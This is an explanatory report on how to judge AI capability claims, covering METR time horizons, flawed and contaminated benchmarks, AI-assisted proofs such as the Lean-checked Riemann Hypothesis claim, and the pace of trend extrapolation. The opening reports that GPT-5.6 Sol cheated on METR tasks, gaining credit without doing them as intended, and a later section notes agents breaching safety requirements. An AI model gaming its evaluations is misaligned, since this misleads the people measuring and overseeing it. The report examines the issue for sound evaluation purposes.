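In June 2026 METR published three estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and over 270 hours. The estimates differ in how METR counted attempts in which the model cheated, meaning it got credit without doing the task as intended. Counting these attempts as failures gives 11.3 hours, and counting them as successes gives over 270 hours.

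The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, or more than four and a half doublings. If time horizons double every four months, the difference between scoring rules equals about a year and a half of progress. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so counting every such attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Counting them as successes measures skill at satisfying the scoring program rather than ability to do the task. METR did not regard the June figures as robust. It considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and only the lowest of the three figures is within that limit.

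METR takes no money from AI companies, but Mother Jones points out that the companies decide whether to give it access. During METR's study of research at Anthropic, the company offered a co-author a job, which they declined. METR disclosed the offer, and its updated policy would now require a person in that position to withdraw from the project. It has also acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. None of this shows that METR's findings are wrong, but readers who cannot see the redacted data have to rely on METR's judgement and should know about these ties.

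### Errors in the tests

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from real software projects. A model writes a fix, and automatic tests check whether it works. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. The rate is probably lower among the other 362 problems, since models failed them less often.

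OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training, which is known as contamination. Flawed tests lower scores and contamination raises them, but the two effects do not simply cancel out, because a model that remembers the original programmer's fix can pass a test that rejects every other correct fix. At the top of the scale, a higher score may therefore reflect better memory rather than better programming. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. It also found flawed problems in a related benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

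Scores on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, have shown one of the steepest rises of the past two years. The best model solved about 5% of the original 50 problems when Epoch launched the tier in July 2025. In September 2026 Astra scored 97.6%, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98% and describes as the most the test can measure. Astra then solved the last problem no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

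However, Epoch replaced the test with a corrected version in June 2026, between the two scores. The new version addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and left 43 problems in the hardest tier. The corrections alone cannot explain the rise. Even if errors were equally common in that tier and each had cost the best model of 2025 a correct answer, its true score would have been only about 50%. An author can still say that models went from solving few of these problems to solving all of them, but should not fit a trend line through 5% and 97.6% as if both scores came from the same test. Other benchmarks may need similar repairs, since Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Epoch's reviews have found severe issues in some common ones.

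### An enzyme system and its discoverers

A benchmark at least has a fixed set of tasks. When a company announces a scientific discovery, outsiders often have to work out what the task was and who did which part of it.

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, Reuters reported. A research group in Copenhagen said in The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

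The group's account tells us more about what Claude contributed than about whether the enzymes work. If it is accurate, the episode is evidence that AI can help specialists finish work that was already far along. To argue that AI can find new biology by itself, a forecaster would need to know what Claude would have found without the group's four years of results.

The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help* describes a paper in which the mathematician Johannes Schmitt labelled each paragraph as written by a human or an AI, with links to the prompts and conversations. This lets readers check a claim that a model worked alone, but it takes a lot of time, and the labels cannot fully capture the work of choosing a question or correcting an answer.

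### Hundreds of proofs at once

Mathematics became the main source of claimed AI discoveries in the autumn of 2026. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results, most of them produced by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that, by OpenAI's count, about 42% of the main results had such a proof. OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data and acknowledged that some of the results without one could contain errors. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts less than a day after release. A wrong sign had invalidated the argument in one and undermined the two that built on it. OpenAI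 revised 14 others.

Three withdrawals out of 722 would mean an error rate of 0.4% only if someone had checked all the rest. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory, and found seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), expects most of the results to be right or repairable, and some to contain errors that may be serious.

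OpenAI has not published the problems that its model failed to solve, although it puts their number in the thousands. If that means at least 2,000, the model solved at most about one problem in six. Sutherland wants OpenAI to release the failures too. An earlier announcement has the same gap. In it, OpenAI reported solving ten long-standing problems for less than $2,000 each. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, remarked that there was no information on how many other problems had cost $2,000 without being solved.

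The number of attempts on each problem also matters. If a model has a probability *p* of solving a problem in one attempt, and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model with a 5% chance of success per attempt would have a 92% chance of solving the problem within 50 attempts. This can be good enough in mathematics, because Lean can identify the attempt that worked. It would be much less useful to a manager with 50 business plans and no way to tell which is sound.

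OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, shows a limit of formal checking. The problem is one of seven that each carry a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the model took about 88 hours to find its solution, and that formalising and verifying it took another 17. The proof passed in Lean, but Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* notes that mathematicians still disagreed about whether it answers the original question. OpenAI had solved a version in which an outside force acts on the fluid.

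According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), human specialists have worked through OpenAI's proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann Hypothesis, but not other recent AI proofs.

### The Riemann Hypothesis

The Riemann Hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about the points where the zeta function equals zero. These points help mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. The hypothesis states that every such point, apart from the negative even numbers, has a real part of exactly 1/2.

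In August 2026, Claude failed to prove the hypothesis but found a related result. Some people mistook this result for a proof, and *Scientific American* ran a correction titled *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the hypothesis. He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code, but no conventional paper.

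Eight days before, Buzzard had set out four questions to ask about any proof that someone describes as checked in Lean, which Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* explains. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four within a day of the announcement:

| Question | What the checkers found |
|---|---|
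| Is the formal statement the right one? | It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it without errors |
| Does it prove exactly that statement? | Two independent tools confirmed the match |
| Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a flaw in Lean? | Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it |

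The answer to the first question is especially strong because neither Alpöge nor Claude chose the wording of the formal statement. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described adding it to Mathlib more than a year earlier. Without a statement written independently like this, a flawless proof can establish something easier than the result named in its title.

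*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) contains a detailed log of Sutherland's own checks. All 175,187 files compiled, and the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. The checkers are ordinary programs that follow fixed rules, and other people obtained the same results, which should ease any concern that it was circular to run them with Claude Code, an Anthropic product. Alpöge also claimed to have proved the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, but Sutherland notes that the code covers only one family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions.

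There is therefore very little doubt that the proof is correct, but mathematicians do not yet understand it well. One expert told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that Alpöge's note "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that only the Lean code made it worth taking seriously. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the code from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, which may make it easier to study. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing* (2026) reports that in early December the Clay Institute had still not decided whether to award its prize. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

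### From a proof to general ability

Lean checks a proof the same way regardless of who wrote it, so its verdict does not show how much of the work Claude did. The main evidence for Claude's share comes from Alpöge, who works for Claude's maker. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* summarises his account. He started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics and found a substitute for a technique that does not work for whole numbers. The substitute was a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long it had to be. Alpöge credits Claude with the crucial steps and admits that he is not yet an expert in them.

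If this is right, Claude did mathematics that a specialist could not immediately follow, though a specialist had pointed it in a promising direction. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* quotes a news report in which the mathematician Steven Strogatz compared the pair to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse". Alpöge used an internal version of Claude, and when the result was announced, it was unclear how much computing power the work had taken. Outsiders can recheck the proof but cannot repeat the process that led to it.

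The result is still strong evidence against the view that AI can only solve problems of modest difficulty. It also came sooner than many people expected. Shortly before, superforecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Clay problem by the end of the year, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

People also disagree about how much the proof reveals about general ability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about superintelligence, wrote that people had named this problem in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Understanding AI takes that reading seriously but also considers it possible that the skills behind the proof do not extend far beyond fields such as mathematics and coding, in which case a model might prove great theorems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

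There are two reasons to be cautious about treating a mathematical proof as a sign that AGI is near. Mathematical answers are unusually easy to check reliably, so a model can try many approaches and discard the failures, but most of the work that definitions of AGI cover has no comparable check. Mathematics also counts for only 10% of the total in the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, so no proof could by itself bring a system close to AGI under that definition.

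Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, may have come close to the same goal without AI. After almost 12 years of work, he released an incomplete draft proof on the day of Alpöge's announcement. His former thesis adviser, Brian Conrad, found it credible and without major gaps. If the draft holds up, Claude's proof will still be remarkable for its speed, but it will not be evidence that the problem required AI.

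### What to report about a result

An author who uses a recent result as a premise should tell the reader:

- which model produced it, with what settings, on what date, and whether the public can use that model;
- which harness and tools the model had, and whether any model in the comparison had the same ones;
- how many attempts it made on each task, how many tasks it failed, and what the work cost;
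- which version of the test the evaluators used, and what errors they know of;
- whether the model could have seen the answers in training or received unpublished findings from people;
- how the evaluators counted cheating, and what the score would be under another rule;
- who ran the test, who controlled their access, and what outsiders can repeat;
- for a discovery, what the people involved contributed, and who has checked which part of the claim.

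## Extending a capability trend to a date

Forecasters estimate a date by extending a trend through many test results, since a single result isn't enough. They often use METR's time horizons, because hours of skilled human work are easier to picture than points on a benchmark.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method with a set of 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They worked in four steps:

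1. They timed people. Skilled professionals made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. The shortest tasks took seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, and the longest took 30 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which gives one very slow person less influence than an ordinary average would. For 21 tasks the researchers had to rely on estimates.
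2. They ran each AI model on each task about eight times, and software marked every attempt as a pass or a fail.
3. For each model, they fitted a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task, and read off the length at which the chance is 50%. This is the model's 50% time horizon.
4. They plotted the horizons on a logarithmic scale against the models' release dates and fitted a straight line.

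The curve in the third step is a logistic one, which falls from near 1 for very short tasks to near 0 for very long ones:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *β* is 1, the model has an 80% chance on tasks a quarter as long as its horizon and a 20% chance on tasks four times as long. For OpenAI's model o1, the fit gave a horizon of about 39 minutes.

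A straight line on a logarithmic scale means a constant doubling time, which Kwa and colleagues estimated at 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. As a rough check, the horizon grew from 2 seconds for the first model, GPT-2 (February 2019), to 110 minutes for the last, o3 (April 2025). That is 11.7 doublings in about 2,250 days, or one every 193 days.

A time horizon measures task difficulty, though people often take it to be how long a model can work unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model's chance of success also varies between tasks of the same length, so a 50% horizon does not mean that it has an even chance on each one. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. It always succeeded on a third of the tasks of about that length, always failed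 on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, a revision with 228 tasks. It increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31.

### From a horizon to a date

If the doubling time stays constant, the date follows from one formula:

date = start date + doubling time × log₂(target horizon / current horizon)

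METR evaluated an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and put its 50% horizon at 16 hours or more. A common target is a working month of 167 hours. Kwa and colleagues chose it partly because new employees often begin to contribute after about a month, so an AI with that horizon might be able to learn a job's context as a person does. Going from 16 hours to 167 takes 3.4 doublings (log₂(167/16)), and going from 16 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes 7.0.

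| Doubling time | Origin | Working month | Working year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | Models released since 2024, Time Horizon 1.1 | January 2027 | November 2027 |
| 122 days | A round four months | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 207 days | Models from 2019 to 2025, original tasks | February 2028 | February 2030 |

The three dates for the working month span 13 months, and those for the working year span 27 months. The range widens because an error in the doubling time is multiplied by the number of doublings remaining.

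The starting point is also uncertain, since METR's 95% interval for Mythos Preview's time horizon runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. Starting from 8.5 hours adds 0.9 doublings to the number needed to reach a working month, and starting from 55 removes 1.8. With a doubling time of 122 days, the horizon could reach a working month between September 2026 and August 2027. With a doubling time of 89 days, it could do so as early as August 2026. An AI with a month-long horizon could therefore have existed by autumn 2026, and METR's tasks would have been too short for METR to detect it.

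Requiring higher reliability makes the projected dates later. On the same logistic curve, the 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*). Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, with almost the same doubling time. If they are five times shorter, reaching a given task length at 80% reliability takes another 2.3 doublings. The projected date for a horizon of one working month is then August 2027, February 2028 or June 2029, depending on the doubling time.

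For recent models, the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons may be more than fivefold. In a March analysis of how modelling choices affect the results, METR (2026) reported a 50% horizon of 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and an 80% horizon of little more than one hour. Part of that gap comes from the logistic curve used to estimate the horizons. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and the curve can only fit those failures by becoming shallower, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. Reasonable alternatives cut recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised 80% horizons by up to 100%.

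*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) suggests a simpler rule, a half-life, under which a model's chance of success halves with each additional *h* of task length, as if it ran a constant risk of failing at every moment. The paper also draws attention to the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. A strict half-life would make the 80% horizon about a third of the 50% horizon, a smaller gap than METR measured. Nobody has good data at the level of reliability many employers would want. Measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 varied tasks at each length, with almost no scoring errors.

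### Which models to include

The doubling time depends heavily on how far back the data go, and to a lesser extent on the tasks:

| Models included | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The 197-day figure is based partly on old data because METR did not rerun the three oldest models. Among models released since 2023, progress looks about a fifth faster when measured with the new tasks. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Both changes made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty from the old ones.

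Researchers who fit a trend to a long window of data have more models to work with and are less likely to mistake a lucky year for a trend. In 2025 Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in the faster trend since 2024, because it relied on only seven models. A short window is better if companies have changed how they build AI, since older models are then a poor guide to the current pace.

Mythos Preview offers a rough test of these trends. METR's revised estimate for o3, released in April 2025, was 121 minutes. Over the next eleven months, a doubling time of 207 days would have raised the horizon to about 6 hours, 122 days to about 13 hours, and 89 days to about 27 hours. The interval for Mythos Preview starts at 8.5 hours, so the 207-day trend predicted too short a horizon, even when extrapolated from o3, which was already above the long-run line. The test cannot distinguish between the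 two faster rates, and it uses only one model.

An error in a model's estimated time horizon shifts the forecast date much less than an error in the horizon's growth rate. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with o1, whose horizon needed to double about eight times to reach one working month. At the old pace, that would have taken 4.8 years. Halving o1's horizon would add only 0.6 years, while halving the speed of progress would add another 4.8.

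Several known problems with METR's time horizon estimates each amount to less than one doubling, or a few months of progress. When METR left out the tasks that anyone can look up, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, to just over seven hours. A correction to the fitting procedure lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. Errors in estimated task lengths may have inflated the best models' horizons by roughly 30%, although METR could not rule out a larger effect or none.

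An error that grows with task length is more serious, because it changes the slope of the trend. METR had human timings for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or longer and estimated the rest. Its fastest trend has roughly eight doublings in two years, or one every 89 days. If the estimates for the long tasks were double the true times and those for the short tasks were right, one of those doublings would be spurious and the real doubling time would be about 101 days. Progress would still have accelerated, but the trend would reach tasks that take a person a working year almost three months later.

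### Which curve to extend

The doubling time may not be constant. Kwa and colleagues chose an exponential curve because linear growth and hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a particular date, both fitted the data badly. They considered more flexible curves but thought that a dozen models were too few to fit them reliably. They also pointed out that the early part of an S-shaped curve looks like an exponential, so a good fit to past data does little to show when growth will level off.

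Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared eight curves, including a straight line, two separate lines, a quadratic, an exponential and a hyperbola, on four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index from WeirdML, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code. Because METR's horizon was on a log scale, a straight line meant that it had a constant doubling time, and a line that curved upward meant that the doubling time was shrinking.

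The researchers fitted each curve to the early data only and checked how well it predicted later models' results. They then added one more data point and repeated both steps. Their main score was the average prediction error over the following six months. This is a better test than how closely a curve fits past data, which usually favours the most flexible curve.

Progress had accelerated on the ECI, the METR horizons and the mathematics index. On all three, a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted progress best. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, and companies began to release them in 2024. They brought a one-off jump in scores and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. On WeirdML, a single straight line did best. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools,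 which may be why the new training methods helped less. But the data included only about a year of models from before reasoning models arrived, so a break could be hard to detect.

Fitting a single line to models from before and after the jump overstates the continuing rate of progress, because the slope includes a one-off gain. The safest estimate of the current pace would use only reasoning models, but these cover a short period.

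Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate, because several accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the best one. Its main test also looked only six months ahead. Curves that differ little over six months can differ by years when extended to 2030, and some well-known forecasts assume each doubling takes less time than the one before. The three measures that accelerated are all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check work automatically and companies can easily train models by rewarding correct answers.

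### Which measure to use

METR's method needs a measured or estimated human completion time for every task, while the ECI needs none, so it can draw on many more benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the ECI's method. Google DeepMind funded the work and employed two of the paper's five authors.

The difficulty they wanted to solve is that benchmarks wear out. Old models score zero on new tests and new models get everything right on old ones, so no single test covers a long period. Ho and colleagues assumed that each model has one number for its capability, *C*, and each benchmark one for its difficulty, *D*. The score then follows another logistic curve:

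score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

where *α* describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If *α* is 1, a model one unit better scores 73%. A computer finds the values that best reproduce all the known scores together, which in this case were 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared through others that overlap with both.

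The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. Ho and colleagues set zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning about sentences. On their scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 2.65. The published ECI has the same structure but different units, and GPT-5 scored 150 on it.

The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Ho and colleagues extended this trend for three years and got a capability score of about 4.4 in October 2028. That score is hard for most people to interpret on its own, so they gave two comparisons. The gain would equal three more jumps the size of the one from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. The score would also correspond to a time horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30, based on the relationship between their scores and METR's time horizons.

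The second translation, from capability to horizon, is sensitive to small errors because the horizon grows exponentially with capability. An extra 0.1 units of capability lengthens the horizon by about 45%. Ho and colleagues say in the text that their trend matches a doubling time of around five months, but the calculation in their footnote gives four months. Over three years, the shorter doubling time produces a final horizon more than three times as long.

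The rough agreement with METR still has some value because the ECI covers a much wider range of tests. Both methods show fast and fairly steady progress, so the pace is unlikely to be a quirk of METR's tasks. But two models with the same ECI score can differ in the abilities that matter for a milestone. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involves images.

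### Past the longest task

Extrapolating to tasks that take people a working month extends the trend to future dates, as every forecast does, and also to tasks longer than any METR has used. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, the range in which METR considers its measurements unreliable, and none takes more than 30 hours. A working month is more than five times as long as the longest task, and a working year is more than sixty times as long. In its February progress report, METR (2026) called the task set "now nearly saturated".

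Tasks may not get harder for AI at a steady rate as they get longer. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models. They estimated each task's difficulty for AI from which models passed it, then compared that difficulty with how long the task takes people. Difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time over most of the range, but hardly rises at all between about 2 and 30 minutes. A jump in horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

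Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, and their own measure of ability, estimated without assuming a straight-line relationship, followed almost the same path as METR's horizons. But they see no reason in advance to expect tasks of a week or a month to continue the pattern. Horizons could jump from days to months with little real improvement if difficulty levels off again as tasks get longer, or stall while models keep improving if difficulty rises steeply.

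It is also unclear what a very long horizon would mean. In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa calls speculation about horizons of months or years "fraught". Most projects of that length require people to work together, while METR's tasks are all self-contained. None of them involve an AI working with a person, so METR's data cannot show whether an AI with a three-year horizon would need the same guidance from a manager as a person on a three-year project, or none.

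METR acknowledges in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) that all the original tasks involved software engineering or research, so the dates in the table above are for that kind of work.

*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, clearly states the limits of its extrapolation. It extends METR's trend to estimate when models would reach time horizons of a workday, workweek, workmonth and workyear, leaving out models with horizons above 16 hours. Its date ranges come from recalculating the trend 10,000 times with different random selections of models. The paper says that these ranges do not cover uncertainty about METR's tasks, and that the dates are an extrapolation "if the fitted trend continues", not a forecast that AI agents will replace software products.

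### "5000 times more capable"

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue that advanced AI is more dangerous in an economy that pursues endless growth. To show how fast AI is improving, they extend METR's 80% time horizons to 2030, assuming that they double every seven months. They conclude that AI in 2030 will be "roughly 5000 times more capable" than GPT-4 and 200 times more capable than GPT-5.

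The arithmetic behind the projection of an AI "5000 times more capable" than GPT-4 is correct. A factor of 5,000 is 12.3 doublings, which at seven months each take a little over seven years from GPT-4's release in March 2023. But "capable" is the wrong word, because the trend measures the length of the tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. That length was about a minute for GPT-4, so the projected AI could do software tasks of around two working weeks and would fail one in five. Such a system would be remarkable, but readers would picture something very different from the phrase "5000 times more capable".

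O'Neill and colleagues' projection implies that GPT-5 is 25 times as capable as GPT-4, but the scores they cite from Hendrycks and colleagues in the same paper make it about twice as capable. Neither ratio measures capability itself, because no one has a scale on which it makes sense to say that one mind has twice the ability of another.

Practical value does not grow in proportion to time horizons either. Kwa writes in his note that doubling the time horizon does not double the degree of automation. Even if a model needs half as many human interventions, its remaining failures will probably be more complex and take longer to fix. O'Neill and colleagues add that it "remains to be seen" whether the trend applies to real-world tasks. This caution about the data is sensible, but it does not correct the unit. They could have written that, if the trend continues, AI will complete software tasks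 5,000 times as long as those GPT-4 could complete, at the same success rate.

### Whether the causes will last

A trend is better grounds for a forecast when people know what causes it and have reason to think the causes will continue. For AI, the causes usually proposed are larger training runs, the money that pays for them, and more efficient algorithms. Kwa and colleagues note that the computing power used to train the most impressive language models grew at least 10,000-fold between GPT-2 and 2025. That is about 13 doublings, while horizons doubled nearly 12 times. This similarity makes it risky to assume that horizons would keep growing at the same pace without the growth in compute, though it does not prove that compute was the cause.

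Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, built an argument on such causes in *The case for AGI by 2030* (2025). He identified four drivers of progress: larger base models, training models to reason, letting them think for longer, and better software for multi-step tasks. More compute and more research effort support all four. He expected these drivers to continue until 2028 and perhaps 2032, after which money, electricity, chips and researchers would become serious constraints. He argued that several more years at the recent pace could produce AI able to do much of the work of AI research. Todd concluded that either AI reaches a transformative level by around 2030 or progress probably slows.

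Physical limits on training compute help to explain why 2030 appears in so many timeline claims. The analysis of these limits that Shah and colleagues rely on found that a training run in 2030 could use 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4's. At the fourfold annual growth they report, companies would reach that level 6.6 years after GPT-4, by late 2029. The two faster trends in the table reach a working year before then. The slowest reaches it in early 2030, at about the point where the evidence no longer supports continued growth.

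A slowdown in spending alone could delay the projected date by years. In the 2023 figures from Bengio and colleagues, spending tripled each year, which accounted for nearly half of the doublings in effective compute. If spending stopped growing, better chips and algorithms would still multiply effective compute by 3.5 each year. If the growth of time horizons slowed in proportion from March 2026, an initial doubling time of 122 days would bring them to a working year in the summer of 2030 instead of July 2028. With an initial doubling time of 207 days, they would reach it in 2033 instead of early 2030. The delay could be longer, because researchers also need compute to find better algorithms.

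In a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his essays about AI and compute, the philosopher Toby Ord said he expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He has argued that much of the recent improvement came from letting models use more computing power for each answer. This is harder to scale up than training because companies pay for the extra computing power every time someone uses the model, while they can spread the cost of a training run over many users.

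In 2025, developers could still have spent much more on each model run before it cost as much as human labor. Kwa and colleagues found that more than 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a human expert would have charged. However, most models stopped improving long before they reached their spending limits, so extra money would have helped only if there were better ways to use it.

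Kwa and colleagues were unsure whether the trend would speed up or slow down. They thought limits on compute would slow it somewhat and better algorithms would partly offset the slowdown. Training models to act over many steps might speed the trend up further, or might only give a one-time gain from easy improvements. They expected substantial automation of AI research to begin when time horizons reached tens of hours, about where METR's measurements stopped being reliable.

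## Whether test scores carry over to real work

A forecaster who projects a time horizon of one working month and concludes that AI could do a month of someone's job is assuming that test performance carries over to real work. Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that AI does much worse on real work than on test tasks of the same length. Forecasters disagree about how much this should change their predicted dates.

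### Why tests are easier than jobs

Test designers need tasks that many models can attempt under the same conditions and that software can grade, so they state what counts as success, supply every file the model needs and avoid problems that require a conversation with a colleague. An employee often starts from a vague request, relies on project knowledge that nobody wrote down, and may learn only weeks later whether the work was any good.

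METR's *AI R&D Evaluation Report* describes research-engineering tests of agents (models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks). METR acknowledged that its tasks were smaller than real research engineering, with clearer goals and quicker feedback. Quick feedback suits AI agents, which submitted new solutions more than ten times as fast as human experts, and two models from 2024 each beat all nine experts on one optimisation problem. In July 2026, METR (2026) added that benchmarks for AI research often don't resemble work at the frontier, and that most have no human score, or only a score for what people achieved in 8 or 40 hours.

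Tests can also understate AI's abilities. METR's human testers failed a substantial fraction of their attempts, and when METR measured them with the method it uses for models, the average tester's time horizon was around one hour. A short horizon is therefore weak evidence that a model is worse than a person.

Some researchers have built tests that look more like ordinary work. ShellBench draws on more than 10 million anonymised interactions with AI agents, and its tasks involve emails, calendars, receipts, outdated information and phishing attempts. According to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, the best agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta failed over a third of the time. GPT-6 Astra came first, but it succeeded on all three identical runs for fewer than half of the tasks. About 10% of the attempts that produced a generally correct result still broke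 a safety requirement, which a test that checks only the result would miss.

### Trials with working programmers

In the first half of 2025, METR ran a randomised trial on real programming work. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, splitting large ones into pieces of an hour or two. For each task, METR then decided at random whether the developer could use AI. One of the developers, Domenic, worked on jsdom, a project to write most of a web browser engine in JavaScript.

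The tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers believed afterwards that AI had saved them about 20% of their time. Willison found this mismatch surprising, and it is a good reason to distrust people's estimates of how much AI helps them. The slowdown was also hard to reconcile with the time-horizon chart, on which the best model of that spring had a 50% horizon of about two hours, the length of the longer tasks in the trial.

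However, the 19% figure applies to tools from early 2025. METR (2026) began a follow-up trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks.

| Group | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Follow-up, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
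| Follow-up, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both intervals in the follow-up include zero effect. METR considers the new data unreliable, mainly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One told METR that he avoided submitting tasks that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in 2. One developer finished none of the tasks for which METR had prohibited AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers more selective. Other developers struggled to report how long a task had taken because they ran several agents at once and worked on something else while the agents ran.

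Most of these problems hide time that AI saved, so METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than the raw figures, though it calls the data "only very weak evidence" of how much larger. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models do speed developers up materially. An author writing in late 2026 who cites the 19% slowdown as evidence that AI does not help programmers is using a result that METR considers out of date.

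Neither trial measured whether AI could do the developers' jobs alone. Even if a tool saves a programmer a fifth of the working day, a programmer may still have to decide what to build and check the result.

### Code that passes and code that maintainers accept

SWE-bench's automatic tests check only whether a fix works, but the maintainers who decide what goes into a real project also care whether others can read the code and whether it fits the rest of the project. METR found in a March 2026 note that maintainers would not accept many of the fixes that pass the tests.

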